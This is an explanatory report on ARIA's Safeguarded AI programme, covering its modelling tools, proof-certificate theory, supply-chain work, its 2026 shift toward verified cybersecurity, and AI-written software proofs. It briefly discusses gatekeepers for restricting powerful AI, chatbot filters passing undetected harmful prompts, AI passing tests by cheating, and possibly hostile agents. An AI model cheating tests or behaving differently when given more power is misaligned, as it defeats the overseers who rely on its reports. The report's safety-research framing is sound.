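Vassilev says his result covers neurosymbolic systems because they also rely on computation. But he restricts it to systems that contain information people must not be able to extract by prompting. A battery controller that receives only measurements and has no secrets is not such a system.

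Gödel's limits apply to proof checkers in general, but their only effect on a gatekeeper is to make it reject some safe controllers that can't be proved safe, because it blocks everything that lacks a valid proof. A typical chatbot filter, by contrast, allows any prompt it finds no reason to block, so it may let through harmful prompts it can't detect.

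## What have ARIA's mathematical and industrial projects produced?

ARIA's projects have produced software for building and simulating models, theory about how to certify large systems, and a detailed study of how AI might manage the supply of medicines. The best-documented industrial team has not yet reported a controller that runs with a safety certificate.

### One language for many kinds of system

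Suppose a refrigerated van carries vaccines that must stay between 2°C and 8°C, and an engineer wants to know how often a batch gets too warm. The van has two discrete states, driving and broken down. Breakdowns happen at random, and the temperature rises continuously once the refrigeration stops. Engineers usually describe these behaviours in different mathematical languages, and a tool built for one often can't handle the others.

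The part of the programme now called Tooling (formerly Scaffolding) is meant to fix this. Its most developed solution so far is a kind of diagram called a stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net. The ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), a blog by the programme's researchers, explains how it works. In a plain Petri net, circles stand for conditions such as "driving", and boxes called transitions move tokens between the circles. In the extended version, each token carries data, such as a temperature, that can change continuously while the token stays in its circle. Each transition also acts after a random delay, and if two are possible, the one with the shorter delay acts first.

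The van might then work like this, with invented numbers:

- While driving, it arrives at a rate of 0.2 per hour (five hours on average) and breaks down at a rate of 0.002 per hour. The chance that a breakdown comes first is 0.002 / 0.202, or about 1%.
- After a breakdown on a 25°C day, the temperature *T* starts at 5°C and follows d*T*/d*t* = 0.05 × (25 − *T*). It reaches 8°C after 3.25 hours.
- Repairs take two hours on average, with the same kind of random delay. The chance that one takes longer than 3.25 hours is e^(−3.25/2), or about 20%.

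So roughly one trip in 500 spoils the vaccines, if we ignore second breakdowns. An engineer can work this out by hand for one van, but hundreds of vans that share depots and mechanics require software, which needs the whole model in one format. The researchers use the same language for an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory.

Petri nets also make some proofs easy. For example, a company might have three vans, each either free or in use. Every transition that removes a token from "free" adds one to "in use", and vice versa. The total is therefore always three, so no plan can send out a fourth van.

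Most safety questions are harder than that. Dei Vilkinsons of HASH, a software start-up in the programme, writes in the ARIA SgAI Notebook that these nets can represent almost all cyber-physical systems (those in which software interacts with physical processes). This helps with modelling but makes safety harder to prove, because no algorithm can settle every safety question about models this general, so a person or an AI still has to find a certificate for each system.

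ARIA's theorists want a broader foundation than Petri nets, one that could combine many existing modelling languages and put hardly any restriction on what a system's states look like. ARIA describes the intended output as a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA still presented this as an aim.

ARIA compares the most ambitious version with the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which led to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Programs used to depend on how a computer physically stored its data. Codd treated all data as tables with a small set of operations, so users could say what data they wanted and the database software would work out how to find it. A common language for models might similarly let one proof checker serve a power company and a drug manufacturer. But tables are much simpler than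 models of vans that break down at random and warm up, and the first commercial SQL databases appeared almost a decade after Codd's paper, while Safeguarded AI ends in 2027.

### Why ARIA bet on category theory

Category theory is the mathematics of composing parts. It describes things mostly by how they connect to each other rather than by what they are made of. ARIA reasons that Petri nets, electronic circuits and the internal structure of computer programs are all diagrams of related objects, so a general theory of such diagrams could apply to all of them.

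CatColab is a modelling tool from the Topos Institute, a research organisation that specialises in this kind of mathematics. *CatColab v0.6* (2026) uses a small predator-prey diagram twice, once for rabbits that eat grass and once for foxes that eat rabbits, then composes the two by specifying that the rabbits in both are the same rabbits.

Equations can be joined in the same way. If the first model has rabbits multiplying at a rate of 0.1 × grass × rabbits, and the second has them dying at a rate of 0.2 × rabbits × foxes, then in the joined model:

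d(rabbits)/d*t* = 0.1 × grass × rabbits − 0.2 × rabbits × foxes

The two contributions add. Category theory supplies general conditions under which joining the diagrams and then deriving the equations gives the same result as deriving the equations first and then joining them. When these conditions hold, two teams can write their parts separately without reading each other's.

Writing a model in a purpose-built language can also rule out mistakes that a general tool allows. The ARIA SgAI Notebook's *Changing the frame* gives the example of spreadsheets, which put few constraints on what people enter and so rely on users' discipline to stay correct. That discipline is harder to maintain when AI writes models faster than people can review them.

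It's less clear that the working tools needed category theory, because other researchers had already shown by 2010 how much these extended Petri nets can express. A better test of ARIA's approach is whether the theory helps people combine proofs, which are harder to combine than equations.

### Building a proof from proofs of the parts

A power grid made of stable regions can be unstable. Suppose two regions each deviate from the correct frequency. At every step, each region keeps 60% of its own deviation and adds 50% of its neighbour's. Either region would settle quickly on its own. But if both start with a deviation of 1, both are at 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 after one step, and the deviations keep growing.

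Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead an ARIA-funded theory project, work on this problem. ARIA's thesis cites their April 2026 paper, *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. A Lyapunov function is a score that keeps falling as a system settles, so it can certify that the system is stable. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part is guaranteed to behave in a certain way as long as its neighbours meet their own guarantees.

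This can work if each region picks up less from its neighbour, say 30% of the neighbour's deviation. Region A's guarantee is then that if both deviations are at most 1 now, its own will be at most 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 at the next step. Region B's guarantee is the same. The two guarantees aren't circular, because each one about the next step relies only on the current step. The larger of the two deviations therefore shrinks by at least 10% per step, and after 22 steps it is below a tenth of its starting value. That larger deviation is a Lyapunov function for the whole grid, found without analysing the grid as a whole.

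Checking regions separately reduces the number of combinations more as the grid grows. If a grid has 100 regions and an engineer divides each region's deviation into ten levels, checking the whole grid at once involves 10^100 combinations. If each region affects only its two neighbours, checking a region together with its neighbours involves 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 for all the regions. An operator could also replace the equipment in one region and recheck only that region's promise.

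The drawback is that each region's promise has to hold in the worst case its neighbours' promises allow. If the figure is 50% again, but A's deviation now pushes B's in the opposite direction, the simple promises still fail because each region can reach 1.1. Yet the grid is stable. If *x* and *y* are the two deviations, the next ones are 0.6*x* + 0.5*y* and 0.6*y* − 0.5*x*, and their squares add up to 0.61 × (*x*² + *y*²). The sum of squares therefore falls by 39% at every step, so it can serve as a certificate of stability. A useful theory of composition has to let the parts exchange richer information than a single upper limit, while keeping that information simple enough to preserve the savings.

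### Certificates for "eventually" and "for every"

Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads an ARIA project called *Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic*. A supermartingale, the score whose average never rises, can be used to bound the chance that something bad, such as a blackout, ever happens. Operators also have requirements about what must happen, such as "every fault is eventually repaired", and temporal logic is the standard way to write these precisely. Testing can't refute the repair requirement, because however long a fault has lasted, it might still be repaired.

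A certificate for this kind of requirement needs a score that falls on average. Suppose a backlog of faults shrinks by one with probability 2/3 at each step and grows by one with probability 1/3. If the score is three times the backlog, it changes by an average of 3 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1 per step, and it can't go below zero. A backlog of 10 has a score of 30, so it takes 30 steps on average to clear, and it clears with probability 1.

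The score may jump up once the backlog is empty. If a storm then causes up to 20 new faults, the crews need at most 60 steps on average to clear them, and the same argument applies again. The certificate therefore shows that the backlog will be cleared again and again, forever. More complicated requirements combine "never", "eventually" and "again and again". A common approach is to turn the requirement into a small state machine that tracks what the system still has to do, then look for a score that depends on both the system and this machine.

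Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey lead a project on quantitative logic, in which a statement has a numerical score as well as being true or false. Training can use these scores as graded penalties for breaking a rule. Phrases like "for every input" are difficult to score. If a controller obeys a rule perfectly on 999 inputs and fails completely on one, the average score is 0.999, which looks excellent. The lowest score is 0, which is correct for safety, but training on the lowest score uses only one input at a time and may be slow. A sound logic for verified machine learning has to give a score that training can use and that still reflects the single failure.

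ARIA is funding work on certificates that are themselves neural networks, for systems such as power grids under neural control. The approach predates the programme. Alessandro Abate, Giacobbe and two colleagues published a paper on neural Lyapunov functions in 2021. Abate now leads SAINT, a project on certifying AI agents, for which the University of Oxford reports £234,000 from ARIA. So ARIA is partly paying experienced people to extend methods that already worked on smaller problems. This makes further progress more likely, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of that progress is due to ARIA.

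ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, of which it listed 15 as active and seven as closed by August 2026. Their subjects range from the logic of string diagrams to the philosophy of category theory, and there is a risk that each project will produce its own language. For now, the programme's practical work seems to centre on Petri nets.

### Storing proofs that many AI agents write

Today's proof software is designed for people, who mostly keep their proofs in text files. ARIA expects many AI agents to work on the same model at once, and text files are poorly suited to that.

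Two agents might each edit their own copy of a grid model in which one power line carries 80 megawatts and has a limit of 100. The first agent connects a factory that needs 15 megawatts, and the second connects a housing estate that needs 12. Each copy stays within the limit, at 95 and 92 megawatts. Programmers' text-merging tools would probably accept both edits because they are in different parts of the file, but the merged grid would put 107 megawatts through the line, which is over the limit.

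ARIA wants a database that stores the model as a structure it can check, rather than as text. In a merge like this one, the database would identify the limit that the combined edits break. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, so agents could build on each other's theorems without trusting each other. It would also keep failed attempts and any counterexamples, which could guide the next search.

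It would also avoid repeating work. If the database holds 50,000 theorems and 200 depend on the overloaded line, a change to that line should require rechecking only those 200.

Working on separate copies keeps the agents fast because they don't have to wait for each other. But as the example shows, merging two correct copies can produce an incorrect whole, so the guarantee has to be checked again at every merge. If most of the agents' edits affect each other, merging could become the new bottleneck.

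Ink & Switch, a software research lab, is building much of this. In June 2026, the lab's *The Buzz Around Backstitch* described Coln, a language and database, then still in development, for storing proofs and rechecking them incrementally. The lab wants Coln to work with existing proof tools such as Lean and to let users search the theorems they have proved.

The lab's other main project is GAIOS, a shared workspace that would connect the programme's modelling tools. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS*, from November 2025, reports that the workspace already controlled who could open each document, but the team was still working on encryption and on how to handle backdated changes from people who had lost access. Its reference server sometimes timed out on large changes or busy documents, so the team was writing a replacement that sends documents in pieces. These problems are ordinary for new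 software, but they matter more here than in an office tool because fleets of AI agents would make far more changes than people do, and some might be hostile.

### Helping people check the specification

A proof can't make up for a bad specification, so ARIA also funds tools that help people write specifications and find the flaws in them. For example, a specification might say "never deliver a batch whose sensor has recorded more than 8°C". A good auditing tool would show the user a delivery that this rule allows even though the sensor's battery died and it recorded nothing.

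HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, a report on using Safeguarded AI for medicines, contains a real example of a misworded requirement. The report lists two key requirements for a proposed system that would plan factories five to ten years ahead. One is that supply doesn't fall far short of demand. The other reads, "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required." HASH obviously left out a "no", which a human reader would supply. But if someone translated the sentence literally into mathematics, an AI could design a plan to build unneeded factories, and a proof checker would correctly confirm that the plan met the requirement.

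HASH leads the work on interfaces and is developing software for defining, reviewing and monitoring these systems. ARIA also wants the interface to direct people's attention to the decisions that need it, since a small team can't read everything that many agents write. This may be the hardest part of the Tooling area to evaluate. Unlike a proof, which is either valid or not, a tool that finds nine out of ten hidden flaws may still leave its users overconfident.

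Other questions about specifications are political and would remain even if the mathematics worked, because a certificate is only useful to people who accept the specification. Suppose three equally large groups rank the qualities they want in an electricity grid: the first ranks them cheap, reliable, clean; the second reliable, clean, cheap; and the third clean, cheap, reliable. Two-thirds of people then prefer cheap to reliable, two-thirds prefer reliable to clean, and two-thirds prefer clean to cheap, so majority voting produces no winner. ARIA funds six teams on social and legal matters, and one of them, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, studies how to combine people's safety preferences. Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about specifications, and Cullen O'Keefe's team at the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows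 the law. A group from Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA studies how to verify an AI's safety while protecting private information, which would matter to a company that must satisfy a regulator without revealing its secrets. The other two teams work on formal models of society and on the governance of organisations that do advanced AI research.

### The software so far

| Software | Purpose | Latest reported state |
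| --- | --- | --- |
| CatColab | Build, join and simulate models | In use, with new releases in March and June 2026 |
| Petrinaut | Model systems as extended Petri nets | Open source, and running inside HASH's platform |
| GAIOS | Shared workspace with version history and access control | Early version in November 2025 |
| Coln | Database that stores and rechecks proofs | In development in June 2026 |
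| alifib | Programming language and proof assistant in which the programs are diagrams | Experimental, according to the ARIA SgAI Notebook |

CatColab is the easiest of these to assess because its developers regularly publish notes on what it can do. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026), the March release, lets users see the equations that the software generates from certain diagrams, so they don't have to derive them by hand and risk mistakes. The June release lets users define their own systems of equations, as long as these contain only sums and products of the variables. As a demonstration, the developers defined sine and cosine by their rates of change (sine grows at a rate equal to cosine, and cosine falls at a rate equal to sine) and imported them into a larger model. Users can also now join models in all the tool's modelling languages and return to any earlier version of their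 work.

CatColab can import Petri nets from Petrinaut, but only as an experimental feature. A new link to a more powerful simulation system has only one proof-of-concept use so far. In a notice on GitHub's *CatColab* page, the developers tell users not to store anything critical or sensitive in the tool. It is useful for building and discussing a model of a power grid, but not yet suitable for running the grid itself.

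It's also unclear how much of CatColab's funding came from ARIA. Myers's ARIA project is at Topos Research UK, and ARIA's thesis lists CatColab among the works the programme draws on, but the Topos Institute doesn't mention ARIA in its June announcement.

When ARIA (2025) invited proposals for the platform and the interfaces, it planned to decide after the first year of work whether to continue. In *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, a request for additional funding, the lab Ink & Switch says of the programme's goals that "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome". It expects its own open-source components to be useful anyway. This seems reasonable, since version control for AI agents would be valuable even if nobody certified a power grid.

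### What the industrial teams did

ARIA designed the first round of industrial projects to find out what customers need, collect data and work out how to evaluate future systems, not to produce finished controllers. A second round was meant to build the systems, but ARIA has since dropped it in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA let the existing projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few.

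In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA still described energy grids and clinical trials as areas to enter once the tools are more mature. This suggests that the first round produced preparatory work in those fields but no system in use.

SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply-chains) has the fullest public record. HASH leads the project and names Oxford's computer science department as its partner in *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). During 2025, the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 people who manage medicine supply at more than 40 companies. It compiled a library of supply-chain processes and worked with Oxford and other ARIA teams to turn them into mathematical models. It also generated artificial supply-chain data so it could build prototypes without access to companies' secrets.

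The interviews give some support to the idea of certificates. People often redid an AI's analysis by hand, even when it rarely made mistakes, because they couldn't trace how it had reached its recommendation, so the AI added to their work. A certificate that software can check in seconds might solve this problem, at least for the properties the certificate covers.

But many of the people HASH interviewed wanted to see the reasoning behind a recommendation, which a certificate doesn't necessarily provide. They also wanted to be able to change the AI's decisions before they take effect. Planners often adjust their current software's output, for instance because they know it overestimates demand in a particular country. If a planner changes a certified plan, the certificate no longer applies, so the software would have to check the new plan quickly enough that the planner can wait for the result.

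HASH developed six possible uses from this research:

- keeping shipments at the right temperature
- moving a recipe from the laboratory to the factory
- dealing with unreliable suppliers
- planning production
- planning factories years ahead
- responding to sudden shortages

For temperature, the AI would predict when a shipment is about to get too warm and choose a response, such as rerouting it or pausing it in cold storage, while trying to keep waste, delay and cost low. It would also have to follow strict rules, including never delivering a batch that has failed a quality check or still needs one. In the blog post on supply chains, Vilkinsons explains that "never" allows for a small, certified probability of breaking the rule.

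That rule is precise enough to prove, given a good model of the shipment. Others on HASH's list need more work. One requires that the system "never recommend actions that increase excursion risk", where an excursion is a spell outside the permitted temperatures. Moving a vaccine almost always carries more risk than leaving it in a good refrigerator, so this rule, taken literally, might stop the system from recommending any shipment. Another requires the system to detect every excursion correctly, which no controller can guarantee if a sensor fails.

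HASH cites an estimate that the drug industry loses more than $35 billion a year to temperature excursions. This shows that the problem is worth solving, but it doesn't measure how much of the loss a certified AI could prevent. Better sensors and ordinary forecasting software might prevent much of it without any proofs.

HASH expects certified control to come late. A company would first combine data from separate systems and write down how people make decisions, then add monitoring and prediction, and then recommendations that people approve or reject. Automatic action is the last of six steps, and it needs formal safety requirements and a model that experts have validated. Getting usable data was the most consistent obstacle. Much of the knowledge needed for the models exists only in the heads of experienced planners, and suppliers may refuse to share their data. The artificial data helps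 with building software, but HASH acknowledges that it needs real data to confirm that a system suits a particular customer.

HASH planned a series of pilots with multinational firms for 2026 to find out whether the most promising uses are feasible and safe, but it has not published results. Petrinaut is running in HASH's commercial platform, where it supports supply-chain modelling and optimisation. This is the clearest case of the programme's mathematics reaching a product. Customers can use it to compare plans in simulation, though simulating a plan many times is still a form of testing.

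## Why did ARIA change course?

ARIA changed course mainly because general-purpose AI was improving faster than it had expected. In late 2025, it cancelled an £18m machine-learning grant for work it now expected AI companies to do anyway. In 2026, it dropped the second round of industrial projects and stopped counting on an international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The total budget stayed at £59m.

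### The organisation that ARIA never funded

The £18m would have gone to a single non-profit, which would have built the AI behind the gatekeeper. It would have copied a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and trained the copies for different jobs. ARIA set four objectives in April 2025. Three were from the original plan: help engineers write world models, check that plans are safe, and train controllers with backups. The fourth was to work out what a world model implies. A grid with 40 power lines, each working or broken, has about a trillion possible states, too many to check one by one, so a neural network would have to learn to estimate the answers or to guide an exact search.

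ARIA first offered a total of £1m to up to five small teams, which would each spend three and a half months writing a detailed proposal. In June 2025, ARIA reported that it had funded "a handful of teams", but its calls and programme page don't name them. Other teams could also apply for the £18m.

ARIA allowed final proposals of up to 50 pages, with up to 40 on how the organisation would govern, fund and secure itself and up to ten on the research. It gave governance, funding and security more space because it feared that the results could help people misuse AI. It also asked applicants to predict how much AI would improve over the two years without their help, and warned that it might fund nobody. So ARIA had already considered that general progress in AI might achieve some of what it was offering to fund.

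Applications were due on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple recalls telling Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would probably reject every applicant. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, as did Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple remembers this happening "so close to applications closing", which suggests September or early October, unless ARIA had moved the deadline.

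The decision left a gap in the plans for the programme's modelling software. ARIA had wanted the new organisation to approve the software's requirements in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in 2027. In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA still listed long-term maintenance as an open question.

### A new director

In early 2026, ARIA announced that it would not hold the second industrial round and would focus on cybersecurity instead. It had planned to choose two to four industrial areas that July.

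Dalrymple then handed the programme to Ammann and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design*, published on 30 April 2026, presents this as a normal handover after almost three years, which is close to the usual minimum term for ARIA's directors. According to ARIA, Dalrymple made the decision himself, and Ammann had effectively been running the programme alongside him. Nothing public suggests that ARIA removed Dalrymple over the cancelled plan, though an agency would rarely publicise such a removal.

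In May, Ammann published the new thesis, which moved the £18m, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the tooling. By November, ARIA had also moved the programme from a research theme called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

It's unclear whether Ammann is still in charge. On 2 December 2026, ARIA's programme page listed Dalrymple as technical adviser but no programme director. Another version of the page, which also describes the new cybersecurity projects, lists Ammann as director. The omission could be an editing mistake or a sign of another change.

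Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was the programme's scientific director. When ARIA (2024) invited expressions of interest in the machine-learning grant, it said Bengio and Dalrymple would support the new organisation. The teams ARIA funded in 2025 could meet both of them at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. ARIA's lists of programme staff from June and December 2026 don't include Bengio. His documented work for the programme centred on the cancelled area, so his role has probably ended, but ARIA doesn't appear to have announced this.

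### Were general AI models catching up?

In November 2025, ARIA gave only the speed of AI progress as its reason and said its belief in the programme's vision was unchanged. The speed of progress explains why it stopped funding machine learning. In 2026, it added reasons that concern whether gatekeepers could make the world safer even if they worked.

Dalrymple said that the leading models of the previous 12 months, four or five in a row, had all been more capable than he expected. He saw the same pattern in measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He now expected that even without ARIA's funding, general models would soon have many of the skills the programme needed.

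To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the new organisation could train a model to handle tasks four times as long as general models can. General models would catch up in 14 months if the length of task they can handle doubled every seven months, or in eight months if it doubled every four. The grant would have run for two years, so ARIA could have spent much of it on skills that anyone would soon be able to buy.

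Later evidence supports the forecast for software. ARIA's 2026 thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The testers estimated that a human engineer would need two to 17 weeks. But that task had a clear target because the program already existed. An AI that models a power grid may fail to detect that it has left something out. AI companies also have less commercial reason to develop controllers that are easy to verify. Dalrymple expected "many" of the skills, but not all, to arrive by default, and he didn't address the four objectives individually.

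A shortage of good applicants may also have played a part. In its original thesis, ARIA listed as an open question whether it could attract strong enough people to the UK for this work. Its requirements for security and outside funding probably reduced the number of applicants further. Dalrymple said he expected to reject everyone because the work was becoming less valuable, but a lack of strong applicants would have made that decision easier.

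ARIA also dropped its plan to keep the machine-learning methods secret. Dalrymple now hopes that AI companies will use ARIA's open-source tools to train their general models. A proof checker is useful for this training because an AI can sometimes pass a set of tests by cheating, while a valid proof has to cover every case. If general models will learn these skills anyway, secrecy would offer little protection despite its serious drawbacks. But ARIA also gave up its chance to decide who could use the methods.

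Faster progress could have helped the original plan, because ARIA could have put a commercial model behind the gatekeeper. So faster progress justifies moving the £18m but doesn't explain why ARIA changed its goal.

### Was powerful AI already available to everyone?

When ARIA dropped the industrial round, it said that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can be used for good or harm, such as finding software flaws for a defender or an attacker. ARIA had wanted to show companies that they could provide customers with only certified products instead of selling general access to such AI.

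"Openly available" could mean that people can download a model or that they can only use it through a company's website. ARIA was comparing its plan with general chat access, so it may have meant either. The difference matters because a company can add restrictions to its own service but can't recall downloaded copies.

In both cases, the plan can do much less to contain AI. A grid operator that uses only certified controllers is protected from its own AI's mistakes, as long as the model of the grid is right. But an attacker with an unrestricted AI can still break into the operator's computers, which is a good reason to work on defence.

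It's a weaker reason to stop work on certified controllers, because the operator would still benefit from a more reliable grid. Dalrymple's other arguments for software seem more relevant to that choice. He said that information technology projects get feedback much faster, and that ARIA needs results sooner if AI is going to change society sooner.

### Had agreement on gatekeepers become unlikely?

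In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA added, without citing evidence, that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The thesis links to the November interview for further explanation, but Dalrymple doesn't mention international agreement there.

The original plan depended heavily on such an agreement. In ARIA's 2024 game, gatekeepers are the better choice only if a player thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to use them too. If the player's confidence falls below that, gatekeepers become the worse choice, even if they work perfectly.

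ARIA's argument is somewhat circular, though, because ARIA gave up on this consensus before it had the demonstration meant to create that consensus.

The word "timely" is a partial answer to this objection. The demonstration was due at the end of 2027, and governments would have needed more time to act on it. AI might already have become dangerous before they agreed. But this reason then also depends on the forecast of fast progress, so ARIA's three reasons are less independent than they look.

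### How the goals changed

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What gets a guarantee | A controller or planning tool for a physical system, such as a power grid | Whatever AI agents produce, starting with security-critical software and hardware |
| What the guarantee covers | The chance of harm when the system is running | Whether the product meets its specification, which can still be a limit on the chance of harm |
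| Who benefits first | Operators of critical systems | People who rely on secure software |
| How it makes AI safer | Powerful AI acts only through gatekeepers, while defences against rogue AI improve | Society becomes harder to attack and its systems fail less often |
| Does anyone verify the powerful AI itself? | No, but it stays in a secure facility | No, and the plan doesn't contain it |
| Does anyone verify its products? | Yes, before and during use | Yes, with monitoring during use for some systems |
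| Who develops the AI | A non-profit that adapts a frontier model in secret | AI companies |
| What counts as success | An organisation uses a certified system in its daily work | Convincing demonstrations, and tools that others can build on |

ARIA changed the programme's purpose more than its mathematics. It still wants to prove limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and it still hopes to certify neural controllers for physical systems eventually. Neither the 2024 plan nor the 2026 plan includes a proof about the powerful AI itself. But the 2024 plan would have restricted what that AI could do, whereas the 2026 plan is meant to protect society while the AI remains unrestricted. The 2024 plan also included better defences, so ARIA has kept that half of its original route to safety and given up restricting the AI.

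The new plan may also depend more on AI behaving well. A proof checker can't catch mistakes in the models and specifications, which AI assistants also help to write. Dalrymple had wanted to limit these assistants to roughly human ability, but under the new plan a small team would oversee a large fleet of agents. ARIA acknowledges that the value of this approach depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and lists as an open question whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

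ARIA's economic target has not shrunk, although the new figure looks smaller. In 2024, ARIA wanted a first application with a present value of billions of pounds, and it now wants applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At the 5.33% interest rate that ARIA used in its game, £300m a year forever has a present value of about £5.6bn.

However, the standard for success is now looser, because ARIA expects others to build the most important applications after the programme ends. This is realistic for a programme that had about a year and a half left, but it will make failure harder to recognise at the end of 2027.

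### Reactions and Dalrymple's later views

The change has drawn little public comment. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), its chair, Matt Clifford, tells Parliament that the agency has made "bold revisions" to keep up with AI. The report describes the change to Safeguarded AI as a way to strengthen the programme's technical foundations and tooling, but that description leaves out the cancelled £18m grant. Still, the decision looks like the kind of flexibility that ministers wanted from ARIA. The agency had set aside only £1m for the first teams, so it could abandon the larger grant fairly cheaply, although applicants lost the time they had put into their proposals.

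Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* suggested that Kathleen Fisher's appointment might raise questions about a shift towards defence. ARIA replied that its mission "stays the same". Her appointment doesn't explain why the machine-learning grant ended, because Gur approved ending it before she took over. She may have influenced the later focus on cybersecurity, since she had run a DARPA programme on secure military software. But Dalrymple was already proposing a formally verified firewall in November, and he cited her programme as evidence that such software can work.

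Dalrymple has also become much more optimistic about AI itself. In *Dialogue*, an online exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that leading language models changed fundamentally somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks they have "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good", meaning that they understand goodness itself and don't merely copy human values. Between 2016 and 2023, he believed that an AI could become brilliant at strategy without becoming more moral. He saw AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, as strong evidence for this.

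Dalrymple's new view is partly a return to an older one. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he recalls writing about 14 years earlier that he wasn't worried about AI risk, because he thought minds would naturally be drawn towards valuing something like sophistication. He later retracted those comments and is now tempted to reinstate them. At least one online commentator found the change strange, since Dalrymple had produced one of the most complete plans for dealing with AI risk.

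His optimism is based at least partly on what he has seen models do, but good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how a model would act with more power. The podcast Your Undivided Attention describes his recent work as questioning AI models about why they say and do things, and says some of their behaviour is concerning.

If Dalrymple is right, the world has less need for gatekeepers against hostile AI. ARIA doesn't give this as a reason for the change, and it's unclear whether his new views influenced the decision. Ammann's thesis doesn't rely on Dalrymple's views, because it leaves open whether current methods for aligning AI will keep working as models improve.

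## Can AI-written proofs secure real software?

AI can now prove that pieces of widely used software are free of certain kinds of bugs, at far lower cost than before. Such a proof can block whole families of attacks. But it doesn't help if the specification leaves out something important, or if an employee gives a password to a stranger.

### Why ARIA prefers proofs to patches

ARIA turned to cybersecurity partly because AI is making attacks cheaper. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Claude Mythos Preview then found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

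Defenders can use the same models to find bugs first. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, supports this but points out that defenders are slower, because they have to write a fix and then get it installed on old systems that operators can't easily switch off. Attackers can use the bug in the meantime. After each fix, nobody knows how many bugs remain.

A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs. For example, a program might set aside 100 bytes of memory for a message without checking the message's length. A longer message overwrites whatever is stored next to those 100 bytes, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control of the machine. A proof that the program never writes a message outside the space set aside for it rules this out for every message.

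Experts used to need years to find a proof that a piece of real software is secure. ARIA is betting that the same progress in AI that helps attackers will also make these proofs quick to find. A small proof checker can verify each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

ARIA goes further and argues that defenders have the natural advantage in "pure cyber", where attackers can only send data to a machine. If defenders prove that no input can make the code misbehave, attackers have no flaw to exploit. This is right in principle, but it requires proofs for everything an attacker can reach. If a company verifies nine of the ten programs that accept messages from the internet, attackers will concentrate on the tenth. ARIA therefore wants teams to work on choke-points, such as a gateway that all traffic must pass through.

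### What verified software cost before AI

The best evidence that proofs can stop skilled attackers comes from HACMS, a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who now leads ARIA, started it. Its teams built formally verified software for vehicles, including Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In one test, DARPA let its red team start with control of the helicopter's camera software, and the attackers still couldn't reach the flight controls.

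The engineers relied on seL4, a small verified program (a "microkernel") that keeps the other programs on a computer apart, and had not proved that the camera software was safe. This is encouraging for ARIA's idea of choke-points, because one verified component protected the helicopter from a component that the attackers already controlled.

But according to ARIA, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one for every 340 lines. At that rate, verifying a program with a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

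CompCert is a verified compiler. It translates C code into processor instructions, and its proof shows that the translation doesn't change what the code does. The project took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs are eight times longer than the compiler. This much work made sense only for small programs that many other systems depend on.

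### How well AI writes verified code

In the 2025 test that Tegmark cited, which used 12,504 specifications, AI did much better in Dafny than in Rust or Lean. The models received only the specification and had no special training for the test. The results are now a poor guide to what the best models can do, because AI has since verified much larger pieces of real software.

One example is zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer. Earlier in 2026, as Ammann describes, the non-profit that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. It also proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data.

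This property is useful, but a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would have it too. The property also covers only files that the library compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send a damaged file that no compressor produced. To protect against such files, the team would need to prove a different property, such as that the decompressor handles any file without corrupting memory.

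Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports the largest result so far. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software unusual inputs to find bugs. Despite this testing, Claude found bugs in them that had gone undetected for years.

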